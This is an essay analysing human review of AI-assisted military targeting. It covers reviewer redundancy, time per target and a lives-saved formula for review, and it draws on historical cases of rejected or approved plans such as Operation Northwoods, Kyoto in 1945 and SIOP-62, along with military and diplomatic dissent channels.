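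Several checkers together can catch more errors than any one of them, but they can also all miss the same ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A target folder that doesn't mention the families living next door has the same kind of flaw, because nothing written in it looks wrong.

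AI reviewers from different companies may be less independent than they seem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions about world events. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling, by which n reviewers with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1 independent people. Spiro tested models that are now old, and used forecasts rather than images, so the figure for current targeting software could be quite different.

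A human reviewer may find the same cases difficult as the software does. In breast cancer screening, the lesions that radiologists struggle to diagnose are also hard for AI, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026). A depot that serves both the army and the town might be as ambiguous to an analyst as to a program. The formula omits this overlap unless the shared 5 per cent includes it.

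It also assumes that people work equally hard whether or not they have colleagues. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warns that extra guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his argument. Unlike spare machine parts, people know when they have a backup, and each may do less because they expect others to make up for it. Sagan called this social shirking. He also described overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. An analyst might send forward a doubtful target, for example, trusting that vetting will catch any problem.

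How much this matters depends on how far people relax. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked Sagan's figures. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which makes a force of six useless. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 5 per cent of its current level, adding guards quickly makes the force almost fully effective. Bunn noted that there were no public data to settle which assumption was right, and suggested collecting some from exercises with mock attackers.

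In the example of three independent reviewers, each would have to miss about 58 per cent of errors before the three together did worse than one careful person who misses 20 per cent. That would take a lot of shirking, but it may be possible. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who monitored an automated system with a partner found 25 per cent fewer failures than people who monitored it alone, and the pairs did no better than individuals. Pairs did better than individuals when participants expected feedback on their own performance. A review chain that records only its joint decision removes that incentive, since nobody can later tell which reviewer missed the error.

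### Minutes per target

The redundancy calculation holds each reviewer's miss rate fixed, but a reviewer with less time will probably miss more. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target proposals a day, close to the pace General Kurilla described, and has 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. If every target needs three separate reviews, each reviewer has 4.8 minutes to read the folder, look at the images and raise any doubts.

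Giving each of the three reviewers an hour per target would take 3,000 hours a day, or 250 people. If the headquarters can't find that many, it has to choose between one longer review of each target and three short ones. Three short reviews are better if the reviewers still catch most errors in 4.8 minutes and don't all rely on the same data. They could be worse if checking a depot means calling another agency and waiting for an answer, because none of the three reviewers would have time to do it.

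Reviewers could use the time better by spending it unevenly instead of giving each target the average. If 900 of the targets are routine and take four minutes each, the reviewers have 108 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if the sorting picks out the difficult targets. Software that has misclassified the depot as an ordinary military site would probably also sort it as routine.

Much also depends on the rule for targets that reviewers cannot check in time. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the 20 reviewers can finish 720 targets a day, leaving 280. Those 280 wait if every strike needs approval, but the force attacks them without a proper check if silence counts as consent.

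In the 1970s Congress considered a bill that would have required it to review federal programmes from zero every few years, to cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that committees swamped with reviews might become lax about programmes that most members wanted to keep, and that agencies could then obtain larger budgets. Compulsory review of every target might similarly strengthen whoever writes the proposals, if tired reviewers start to approve anything that seems better than doing nothing.

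The time calculation is the crudest of the four. It ignores breaks, handovers and fatigue, which make the true figure worse. It also ignores the work analysts do on a folder before the review, which makes a short review more reasonable. And it cannot show how many minutes are enough.

### What review costs

The analysis so far counts every stopped strike as a success. People who want faster targeting reasonably object that the enemy continues to act while a headquarters deliberates. If a missile launcher is about to fire on a town, taking ten minutes to approve a strike may lead to more deaths than a mistaken strike would. Delay can also increase the harm to civilians from the strike itself, for example if the launcher moves from an open field to a spot beside a school.

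Deaths caused by delay are easy to overlook. A wrong strike leaves a crater, named victims and perhaps an inquiry, while people who die because a headquarters hesitated are recorded as victims of the enemy. Officials who fear blame therefore have reason to add more review than would save the most lives. Tsebelis makes the more general point that the ability to act decisively is valuable when the status quo is bad, and in a war it usually is. A force that decides much more slowly than its opponent might also lose the war or prolong it, with far greater losses than those from any single targeting decision. If software becomes more accurate than the people who check it, their refusals will do more harm than good.

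A simple condition captures most of this. Review saves lives overall when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × [r × V + (1 − r) × D]

The left side is the harm that review prevents, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers stop, and H is the number of lives lost in a wrong strike. The right side is the harm that review causes. Reviewers wrongly refuse a share r of the good proposals, each of which would have saved V lives, and they delay the rest, with D lives lost for each proposal delayed.

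In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed strikes, 100 are wrong. A wrong strike kills five people and a good one saves three. One reviewer stops 80 per cent of the wrong strikes, refuses 5 per cent of the good ones, and delays the other good ones, with an average loss of 0.2 lives per delayed strike. Review then prevents 400 deaths and causes 306, a net gain of 94 lives, though fairly small changes to these numbers would reverse the result.

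| Case | Saved by stopping wrong strikes | Lost to wrong refusals | Lost to delay | Net lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 400 | 135 | 171 | +94 |
| Delay costs twice as much | 400 | 135 | 342 | −77 |
| Only 2% of proposals are wrong | 80 | 147 | 186 | −253 |
| Three independent reviewers, each with a veto | 496 | 385 | 154 | −43 |
| Delay costs nothing | 400 | 135 | 0 | +265 |

In the case with three reviewers, all three work at the same time, so they add no delay. They catch nearly every error, but because any one of them can refuse a target, wrong refusals of good targets rise from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. A command could avoid some of these wrong refusals by letting one reviewer's objection trigger a closer look instead of an automatic refusal.

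The case for speed therefore depends on the target. With the original figures, review is worthwhile when more than about 8 per cent of proposals are wrong. The threshold rises to about 22 per cent for a launcher about to fire, where delay might lead to one death on average. It falls to under 4 per cent for a long-standing depot that will still be there tomorrow, because delay does almost no harm. These thresholds support the existing practice of reviewing fixed targets more fully than fleeting ones, and they give little reason to hurry through a long list of buildings.

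A command can estimate some of these quantities by testing reviewers on targets with known answers, which shows, for example, what share of good targets they refuse. The harm from delay is much harder to measure, and the estimate often comes from the people who want the strike. If they exaggerate the harm from inaction, as in the agenda-control example, both the strike and a shortened review look more attractive.

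Counting all lives equally also departs from the law of armed conflict, which forbids direct attacks on civilians even where an attack would save more soldiers. The averages may hide rare disasters. If one wrong strike in a hundred widens the war and kills 1,000 people, the average loss from a wrong strike rises from five lives to about 15. Then, even when delay loses twice as many lives as in the original example, review saves about 719 lives instead of losing 77. A delay that lets an enemy sink a crowded ship could shift the total just as far in the other direction.

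## Archive evidence: Operation Northwoods and other rejected plans

The models above assume reviewers with fixed preferences and known error rates. Declassified files show real officials rejecting plans, often for reasons the planners had not considered. The most notorious example is Operation Northwoods, a set of American proposals from March 1962 to stage attacks and blame them on Cuba. The documents only partly support the usual story that the military proposed it and President Kennedy rejected it, which has made Northwoods a favourite example of civilian control.

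### A request for pretexts

In April 1961 a CIA-organised force of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost within three days. President Kennedy kept looking for ways to remove Fidel Castro. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, he ordered a new covert programme, Operation Mongoose, on 30 November 1961. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, ran it from the Pentagon under a committee of senior officials called the Special Group (Augmented), chaired by General Maxwell Taylor. But the president's brother Robert, the Attorney General, took the lead in the committee and kept pressing for faster results, so one of the programme's main reviewers was also one of its main sponsors.

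On 5 March 1962 Lansdale asked the military for a "brief but precise description of pretexts" that would justify an American invasion, and he wanted it by 13 March. On 7 March the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised that if a credible revolt inside Cuba proved impossible in the next nine or ten months, the United States would have to decide to develop a Cuban "provocation". Both statements appear in the Joint Chiefs' reply to Lansdale, *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962). The request came from the president's own programme, and Lansdale did not ask whether the United States should use a pretext at all.

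The Northwoods document lists nine numbered proposals. Friendly Cubans in uniform could pretend to attack the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, with real fires and mortar shells. The United States could blow up one of its own ships there and blame Cuba, or destroy an unmanned vessel near Havana and publish casualty lists for a nonexistent crew. The most elaborate proposal was to fake the shooting down of a chartered airliner, perhaps carrying college students on holiday. An identical aircraft would carry the passengers, travelling under aliases, and land secretly at an air base in Florida. The original airliner, converted into a drone, would fly on over Cuba, broadcast a distress call about Cuban fighters, and be blown up by radio signal.

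Many of these incidents were fakes designed to kill nobody, but others could have hurt or killed people. The Chiefs suggested a terror campaign in Miami, other Florida cities and Washington, in which agents might sink a boatload of refugees ("real or simulated") and make attempts on the lives of Cuban exiles, even wounding some of them.

The paper contains no legal opinion or moral objection. The drawback it names to disguising an American jet as a Cuban one is that the secret might get out. The drafters recognised that their reasoning held only while an invasion was reasonably certain not to involve the Soviet Union directly, so they wanted projects ready within a few months.

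The Joint Chiefs also recommended keeping the paper from the heads of the combatant commands, American officers assigned to NATO and the head of the US delegation to the UN's military committee. Secrecy was an obvious reason, but withholding the paper also meant that the commander whose forces would have had to invade Cuba had no chance to object to the pretext.

The Chiefs approved the paper on 13 March. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, signed a covering memorandum to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who received it that day, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Lemnitzer called the list a preliminary submission for planning purposes and did not ask McNamara to authorise an attack. He expected other agencies to send their own lists and proposed that officials consider each project later, case by case. He also asked for the Joint Chiefs to take charge of the military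 side. If McNamara had agreed, more planning would have followed, and several people could still have stopped the plan.

### What Kennedy is known to have said

Three days later Kennedy met the Special Group at the White House. Lemnitzer and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, attended, but McNamara did not. Lansdale wrote a memorandum for the record, which a private blog has transcribed under the title *The Lansdale Memo Re* (2021). Kennedy asked whether the group was asking him to decide on American military intervention, and its members promptly said no. Lemnitzer then said that the military had plans for intervention and also for "creating plausible pretexts to use force", such as attacks on US aircraft or a Cuban action somewhere in Latin America.

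Kennedy replied "bluntly" that they were not discussing the use of American force. He added that Lemnitzer might find the army too busy in Berlin or elsewhere to spare the four divisions for Cuba. The next sentence of the transcription is too garbled to show whether he was ruling out force or declining to decide. Kennedy then turned to the danger of newspaper speculation.

Lansdale's record is weak evidence that Kennedy rejected Northwoods. Kennedy objected to committing troops, and his recorded reason was that he might need them elsewhere. Lansdale did not note any objection to staging attacks. It is also unclear whether Kennedy ever saw the written list, because the two examples Lemnitzer gave were among the milder ones.

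Better evidence comes from papers that never mention the pretexts. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962* reports finding no record of the meeting beyond a note to another document, but it prints a CIA summary of the plan approved that day. The plan allowed covert action short of anything likely to inspire a revolt or require US armed intervention. A fake attack intended to justify an invasion falls well outside that limit. On 29 March, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also told Cuban exile leaders that open war against Cuba was not advisable in the present international situation.

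McNamara's answer to the Northwoods proposal is missing. Douglas Horne, who worked for the board that released government records connected with Kennedy's assassination, summarised the 197-page Northwoods file in *Chronology of Document Releases Related to the Formulation of U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997). He listed many papers from the Joint Chiefs but no reply from McNamara. According to The Black Vault's *Operation Northwoods*, the National Archives has said that it holds only one document on the operation. Lemnitzer's departure as chairman later that year does not show how McNamara answered either, since Lemnitzer went on to become NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

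Officials also kept considering the idea after the meeting. On 10 April Lemnitzer told McNamara that the United States could invade Cuba without risking general war and should do so as soon as possible. In a paper from the same day, reprinted in the State Department volume, the CIA's Board of National Estimates also judged that Moscow would almost certainly not start a general war over Castro, but it expected guerrilla resistance, a long occupation and condemnation from allies and neighbours. In August Kennedy approved guidelines under which the Joint Chiefs would keep plans for intervention ready (Taylor, 1962, *Memorandum From the President's Military Representative (Taylor) to President Kennedy*).

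Planners returned to pretexts in the spring of 1963. Horne summarises a Joint Chiefs' study of 1 May that favoured "engineered provocations" over a real revolt because they would be easier to control and time, and that came with a timetable for invading Cuba in August 1964. The Chiefs withdrew the paper from their own agenda in October 1963, and again the chronology shows no formal refusal from above. In March 1962 Kennedy seems to have refused to use force, but he left the planners free to try again.

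### Stimson and Kyoto

Secretary of War Henry Stimson's refusal in 1945 was much clearer, and it was closer to target validation because it concerned a single target on a list. That spring a committee of officers and scientists was choosing cities for the atomic bomb. *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) gives the committee's criteria: an important target in an urban area more than three miles across, vulnerable to blast, and unlikely to be attacked before August. Every option would therefore be a large city. Kyoto, Japan's former capital, headed the list by mid-May.

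General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, took the list to Stimson on 30 May. By Groves's later account, Stimson told him that he did not want Kyoto bombed and that nobody would overrule him. On 1 June Stimson told the head of the air force not to bomb the city without his permission.

The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in The Daily Star's *The man who saved Kyoto from the atomic bomb* that the military kept putting Kyoto back on the target list until late July. By then Stimson was with President Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany. In a cable to Washington, *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the Acting Chairman*, he asked for the names of the targets, "always excluding the particular place against which I have decided", and added that the highest authority had confirmed his decision. His diary shows that he had discussed Kyoto with Truman on 22 July, and he did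 so again on 24 July.

It is not entirely clear why Stimson spared Kyoto. After the war he wrote that the city had considerable military importance but was a shrine of Japanese art and culture. *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (Writers in Kyoto, 2025) questions whether this fully explains his decision. In his diary for 24 July he gave a strategic reason, that bombing the city might make the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. He had also visited Kyoto, and probably few people on the target committee had. In any case, he weighed factors that the committee's criteria left out.

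Stimson's veto saved Kyoto but did not reduce the number of atomic bombs dropped. The final order, on 25 July, still listed four cities, including Nagasaki, a late addition. As in the Romer and Rosenthal model, the value of refusing depended on what would happen instead, and here the planners chose another city.

The order also removed later chances to refuse. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) points out that Stimson approved it personally and Truman never signed it. The air force could drop additional bombs on the listed cities as soon as they were ready, without further orders. After Nagasaki, Truman had to step in to stop a third attack. He may have misunderstood what he had agreed to, since he wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one". A reviewer who has just won an argument over one target may look less carefully at the rest of the list.

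### Dien Bien Phu, the missile crisis and Fracture Jaw

Refusals often involve more than one person. In the spring of 1954, Vietnamese communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured Operation Vulture, a plan to relieve the garrison with American air strikes. Most of the other chiefs did not, and the Army's chief, General Matthew Ridgway, put his objections in writing. On 3 April, leaders of Congress told Radford and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that they would want allies, above all Britain, to take part.

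President Eisenhower made allied support one of his conditions for the strikes. France still asked for them, but the administration declined to act alone, and in late April the British government refused to join. The garrison surrendered on 7 May. Eisenhower never had to reject the plan outright, and historians still disagree about his intentions. Some think he set conditions that he expected to fail, while others think he would have intervened if Britain had agreed. If the first group is right, the British veto changed nothing, because Eisenhower would have found another reason to stay out.

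In October 1962, the decision on how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba was Kennedy's alone. An American spy plane had photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy heard about them two days later. The Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike, and the military prepared extensively for an invasion. Officers drafted a proclamation for an American military governor, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Planned for Military Occupation of Cuba* (2017). McNamara and others argued for a naval blockade instead. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October as a "quarantine".

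Kennedy decided against bombing mainly because a strike might set off a wider war and the general in charge of the aircraft could not promise to destroy every missile. Time probably mattered too. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently. He was praising his own decision, but his secret recordings of the meetings do show opinion moving away from an immediate strike during the week.

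Nobody in those meetings knew the full danger of an invasion. The Soviet force in Cuba had short-range missiles for use against troops, and American officials learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for them had already arrived, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy's choice therefore looks better now than it could have then. He also refused only provisionally, keeping the strike and invasion forces ready, and might have used them if Moscow had not agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October.

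A decision at the top can also fail to reach the people below. Mongoose planners had postponed a raid on the Matahambre copper mine in Cuba, but a commando team attacked it in the middle of the crisis. In its 2019 account, the National Security Archive attributes the attack to missed signals and constant pressure for results. By the time Robert Kennedy got further missions halted later in the month, three infiltration teams had already left for Cuba.

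The 1968 plan code-named Fracture Jaw ended much faster. North Vietnamese forces had surrounded American marines at Khe Sanh, and General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, wanted nuclear weapons available in case the battle went badly. On 10 February he told his superior in the Pacific, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, that he had approved the plan to provide for this. Two days later Sharp ordered him to stop all planning and lock up the papers.

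Accounts differ on why the planning was suspended. The historian Michael Beschloss, whose 2018 book drew attention to the cables, credits President Johnson, who learned of the plan from his national security adviser and feared a wider war. Westmoreland wrote in his memoirs that Washington was afraid the press would find out. Senators and reporters were already asking whether the United States might use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The explanations are compatible, since Johnson may have given the order partly because he expected a leak. Sharp also told Westmoreland in his cable to make sure nobody revealed the planning or its suspension, which fits either account.

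### The Bay of Pigs as a control

Rejected plans alone can't show that the features they share led to their rejection. The Bay of Pigs is a useful comparison because Kennedy approved it. The CIA wrote the plan, the Joint Chiefs reviewed it from outside the agency, and Kennedy could have cancelled it at any point. The landing took place ten weeks after the Chiefs gave their opinion.

That opinion, dated 3 February 1961, listed shortcomings but concluded that timely execution had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Even without full success, the Chiefs added, the landing could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow. Horne describes their support as "rather lukewarm and highly qualified". Many writers have repeated the story that the officer in charge of the assessment had odds of about 30 per cent in mind, but it seems to depend on what he recalled years later, and the conclusion that Horne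 quotes contains no number. The wording was a problem in any case, because readers could take "a fair chance" to mean either that the plan would probably work or that it probably would not. The addition about Castro's eventual overthrow also meant that almost any result could count as progress.

Kennedy changed the plan as well as approving it. He wanted a quieter operation that would hide the American role, so the CIA moved the landing to a more remote site, and he later cancelled an air strike. The February assessment covered the earlier version. It is doubtful that the original plan would have done any better, but the case suggests that the power to amend a proposal, an advantage in the models, helps only a reviewer who knows what each amendment will do.

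The Chiefs still favored invading Cuba after the Bay of Pigs failure. When McNamara asked for options immediately afterwards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) compared several courses of action and judged American military force the best suited to overthrowing Castro.

| Plan | Who refused | Stage | Grounds | Time | Written trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwoods, 1962 | Kennedy, in effect | List of ideas for further planning | Troops might be needed elsewhere | 11 days from request to reply | Lansdale's notes; no known formal rejection |
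| Kyoto, 1945 | Stimson, backed by Truman | Target list, before the final order | Culture; relations with Japan after the war | 8 weeks | Telegram and diary |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Eisenhower, with Congress and Britain withholding support | Proposal, before any order | No allies | About 5 weeks | Official minutes and cables; motive disputed |
| Strike or invasion of Cuba, October 1962 | Kennedy | Detailed plans, with forces preparing | Wider war; some missiles might survive | 6 days | Secret recordings |
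| Fracture Jaw, 1968 | Johnson, by most accounts | Plan approved by the commander in Vietnam | Wider war, or fear of a leak | 2 days | Cable ordering a halt |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Nobody | Carried out | Chiefs saw "a fair chance" | 10 weeks | Chiefs' memorandum |

The plan approved in 1961 had the longest review in the table, and Fracture Jaw, which was rejected, had the shortest, so a longer review does not by itself lead to a refusal. Every plan in the table had an outside reviewer who was free to say no. Those conditions may be necessary, but they were not enough to stop the 1961 plan.

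The person who refused a plan usually had a concern outside the planners' brief, such as Berlin, postwar Japan, the British government or the newspapers. Kennedy also had one in 1961, hiding American involvement, but it led him to change the plan rather than drop it. This is only a plausible pattern, because there are just six cases and they were chosen because they are famous.

### Why rejected plans are a biased sample

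Even a complete archive of refusals could not show how often review fails. If officials stopped 18 reckless plans in a decade, the files would contain the same 18 refusals whether the officials had seen 20 such plans or 200, although they would have caught 90 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. Some of the plans that got through would become notorious, like the Bay of Pigs. Others would succeed by luck, fail in secret or be mistaken for ordinary misfortunes of war.

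Archives are an incomplete record of rejected plans. Most bad ideas are probably dropped in a conversation between two officers and never written down. Plans that reach a president leave many documents, but the public sees these only if someone releases them, which may happen for reasons unrelated to the plan. The main Northwoods papers became public in 1997 because Congress had ordered the release of records connected with Kennedy's assassination. A similar list about a different country might still be secret.

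The bias also hides the drawbacks of review. Officers who worked on Mongoose complained about the detail the Special Group demanded and the time it took. According to the National Security Archive, the committee's own secretary called its chairman a "dead hand". The officers may have had a point, because nobody can know which of the delayed missions would have worked. Rejected plans are never tested, so the archive would look the same even if a strike at Dien Bien Phu would have saved the garrison and ended the war on better terms.

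Historians could get closer to a failure rate by counting everything that one committee considered in a given period. In September 1962 the Special Group reviewed a numbered list of covert tasks that the CIA had proposed. Lansdale had marked some of them as policy problems, and the members accepted many of those anyway. Planners dropped one idea, a chemical attack on the Cuban sugar crop, which the State Department lawyer Abram Chayes had strenuously opposed. A count of the whole list would be a better measure of the committee's strictness than Northwoods, though it would still miss whatever the CIA decided not to propose.

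AI decision support could make this kind of count much easier, because software can log every proposal and who approved or refused it. To learn which decisions were right, someone would still have to check a sample of both approvals and refusals against other evidence.

### From a few plans to thousands of targets

Historians of these episodes wrote about presidents and generals, so any lesson for AI is an inference that depends on what researchers say about how people work with decision-support software. Bode's warning about people who join the process only at the end is the most relevant. In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and his advisers discussed the problem for days, added an option that the Joint Chiefs had not recommended, and could have rejected every option.

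On that reading, the cases give some support to having a reviewer from outside the staff that runs the software. Such a person is more likely to raise a concern missing from the criteria for ranking the options. A program that scored pretexts on how convincing they were would have been no more likely than Lansdale's planners to flag Berlin. But the reviewer has to know and care about such concerns. An outsider who sees only the program's summary is in much the same position as Kennedy was when he read "a fair chance".

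The comparison works best for whole plans. A commander could still take a day or a week to consider three courses of action, as presidents did, even if software drafts them in a minute. If drafting takes less time, the commander can decide whether the staff spends the time saved on review.

The comparison is much weaker for targets. Stimson spent eight weeks, on and off, keeping Kyoto off a short list. At the pace General Kurilla described, a command could strike about 55,000 targets in that time, and no cabinet secretary could give even a few minutes to each. Most of the people who review them are junior to the commander who wants the list, whereas Stimson outranked the officers who wanted to bomb Kyoto and had Truman's support.

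A refusal can cover thousands of targets if it becomes a rule. Stimson's order to the air force was in effect a no-strike entry for an entire city, and software could easily apply such an entry to every proposal. A senior official could similarly forbid the program to nominate any fuel depot that also serves civilians, or require a second source for each one. Such rules protect only what someone thought of in advance. Stimson knew and valued Kyoto, but no one with his authority knew and valued Nagasaki in the same way.

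## Written dissent and what became of it

Stimson was able to keep Kyoto off the target list because he outranked the officers who wanted to bomb it. Most people who object to a plan have no such power, but they can put their objection in writing. A written objection may stop the action, change a later one, or help investigators assign blame. The outcome depends largely on who reads it and when.

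### How an objection gets on the record

In an American headquarters, the officer who drafts a proposal usually sends it to the other staff sections, which each concur or non-concur. A section that non-concurs explains why in writing. The drafter tries to settle the disagreement and, if that fails, attaches the objection and a reply to the papers for the commander. This often delays a proposal for a few days, but the commander can approve it anyway. Objectors have little protection except custom, and someone who wanted the plan to go ahead may write their next performance report.

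A military lawyer's written opinion goes to the commander who asked for it. It has no formal power to delay an operation, though many commanders will not act without one. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice to commanders, but it does not protect the lawyers' jobs. In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force to avoid what he called "roadblocks", as The Intercept (2025) reported.

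American diplomats have a more formal system, the State Department's Dissent Channel. It grew out of a 1971 rule that let officers who could not agree with a recommendation file a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history by the diplomats' professional association, AFSA. As the Congressional Research Service described the procedure in 2017, the department's policy planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The staff generally also passes the message to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The policy continues in the meantime, so a reply that takes six to twelve weeks would come too late to stop an air strike.

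The 1998 text of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* threatens disciplinary action against anyone who retaliates against a dissenter or leaks the dissenter's identity. Legal protection is less certain. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, warns that whistleblower statutes do not always cover disagreements about policy, and that nobody has tested whether they cover the use of a dissent channel. It is hard to tell how often the department's channel works, because the messages are kept secret. The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the diplomats' own magazine, says recent dissents prompted new policies, but those messages are still classified.

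A complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, goes outside the objector's chain of command. The inspector's staff must assess the complaint, but they need not open a full investigation and cannot halt an operation. The law forbids reprisals against service members who report suspected lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a public danger to an inspector general. An analyst who merely thinks the software has misread a photograph of the depot may have none of these to report.

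### Ridgway and Indochina

General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff in 1954, believed that an officer who disagreed on a major issue should write the objection down and sign it. He thought civilian leaders could reject military advice but should not pretend their advisers had agreed with them (Crane 2021, *Matthew Ridgway and the Value of Persistent Dissent*).

On 31 March 1954 Admiral Radford asked the other chiefs whether they should recommend an immediate offer of air support to the French at Dien Bien Phu. Ridgway (1954), in *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)*, recorded his answer as an "emphatic and immediate 'No'". He argued that the outcome of the battle would not decide the war, and that intervention would greatly increase the risk of a general war. He also thought that the chiefs should not recommend a foreign policy unless the President or the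 Secretary of Defense had asked them to. Radford put the question twice more, the last time as a request from the Secretary. Ridgway still said no, even though this request met his procedural objection.

Ridgway sent his memorandum to Radford and the other chiefs, who also put their positions in writing. Shepherd called the air strikes "an unprofitable adventure" in *Memorandum by the Commandant of the United States Marine Corps (Shepherd)* (1954). Twining, the Air Force chief, was the most favourable, but in *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force (Twining)* (1954) he gave only a "qualified 'Yes'" that depended on French concessions, including American command of the air and naval units. With these papers on file, Radford could hardly have told the President that the chiefs agreed with him.

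It is much less clear that Ridgway's dissent kept the United States out of the war. An Army paper that reached the National Security Council in the first week of April estimated that victory would take seven to twelve American divisions. In *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina*, Petraeus (1987) believes that this paper influenced the discussion, but he finds it hard to judge how much the military's doubts mattered and considers the British refusal decisive. He also notes that the team Ridgway sent to Indochina, often credited with supplying the evidence that won the argument, reported two months after the garrison fell.

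On 6 April, two days after Eisenhower had ruled out acting alone, Ridgway (1954), in *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)*, called intervention in Indochina a "dangerous strategic diversion" because the real source of the enemy's strength was China. If the government decided that it had to use force, he wanted it to threaten China directly and start mobilising, which might have started a far larger war than the one he advised against. He asked the chiefs to forward an accompanying memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, but the State Department's historians could not identify it.

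Ridgway had stopped an operation more directly in 1943, when his superiors ordered his division to parachute into Rome. He expected the Germans to destroy it before help arrived. His protests did not at first get the drop cancelled, but they persuaded the British commander, General Harold Alexander, to let a small party enter Rome secretly and see whether the Italians could help as promised. The party's leader, Maxwell Taylor, was horrified by what he found and sent four cables recommending cancellation. Ridgway's protests worked because they led to new evidence, but the order to cancel reached him only when 62 transport planes were already circling the airfield.

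Crane attributes Ridgway's tenure of only two years as Army chief to his open disagreements with Eisenhower's defence policy. Open disagreement was less of a risk for a general near the end of his career than it would be for a young analyst.

### The first integrated nuclear war plan

In 1960 the United States combined its nuclear war plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, whose first version was called SIOP-62. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a full strike would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. General Thomas Power ran the planning staff from the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear force. The command was given the job partly because of its computers, but a Navy investigation concluded that it used them for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.

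In November 1960, Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the staff's methods. The briefers stressed how objective their calculations were, but Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that so many steps relied on human judgment that the machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two very important parts of the plan by computer and then redone them by judgment. Kistiakowsky also suspected that the damage requirements led to overkill. He still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect and to start reviewing the instructions for later plans.

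General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan would kill tens of millions of Chinese even if China was not in the war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Burr cites, Shoup asked at a briefing whether the planners could leave China out. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because "it would really screw up the plan". Shoup's written objection is dated 11 February 1961, two months after the Joint Chiefs approved the plan. He argued that the plan broke an existing policy of attacking China only "as necessary", and he asked for routine ways to withhold strikes.

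Four other senior officers sent in critiques between the approval and Shoup's paper. At least one of them, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had already given up on stopping the plan. In November he had suggested that his commanders treat it as a "good first effort" and press for changes later. SIOP-62 took effect on schedule on 1 April 1961.

The Joint Chiefs ordered studies for the next plan that same day. The subjects included damage criteria, the required certainty of delivery, the system for scoring targets, and flexibility, all of which the critics had raised. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the source of this account, also reports that Power considered the old instructions adequate and was ready to reuse them. In August 1961, after the Navy produced a war game of SIOP-62 with civilian help, he complained of a possible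 security breach, stopped his own staff's hand-played games and had the information destroyed.

The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962. It had five attack options and let commanders withhold attacks from particular countries, including China, which was much of what Shoup had asked for. It did far less to satisfy the critics of overkill. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, notes that the planners still wanted a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage at nuclear sites and assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

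Kennedy and McNamara came into office wanting more choices in a nuclear war and might have rewritten the plan even without the written dissent. Still, the list of studies suggests that the critiques affected what the Joint Chiefs chose to re-examine. The critiques were available to the people preparing the next plan, and the new administration had no reason to defend the old one. SIOP-62 still remained in force for 16 months, a period that included the Berlin crisis of 1961.

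### Southern Command and the boat strikes

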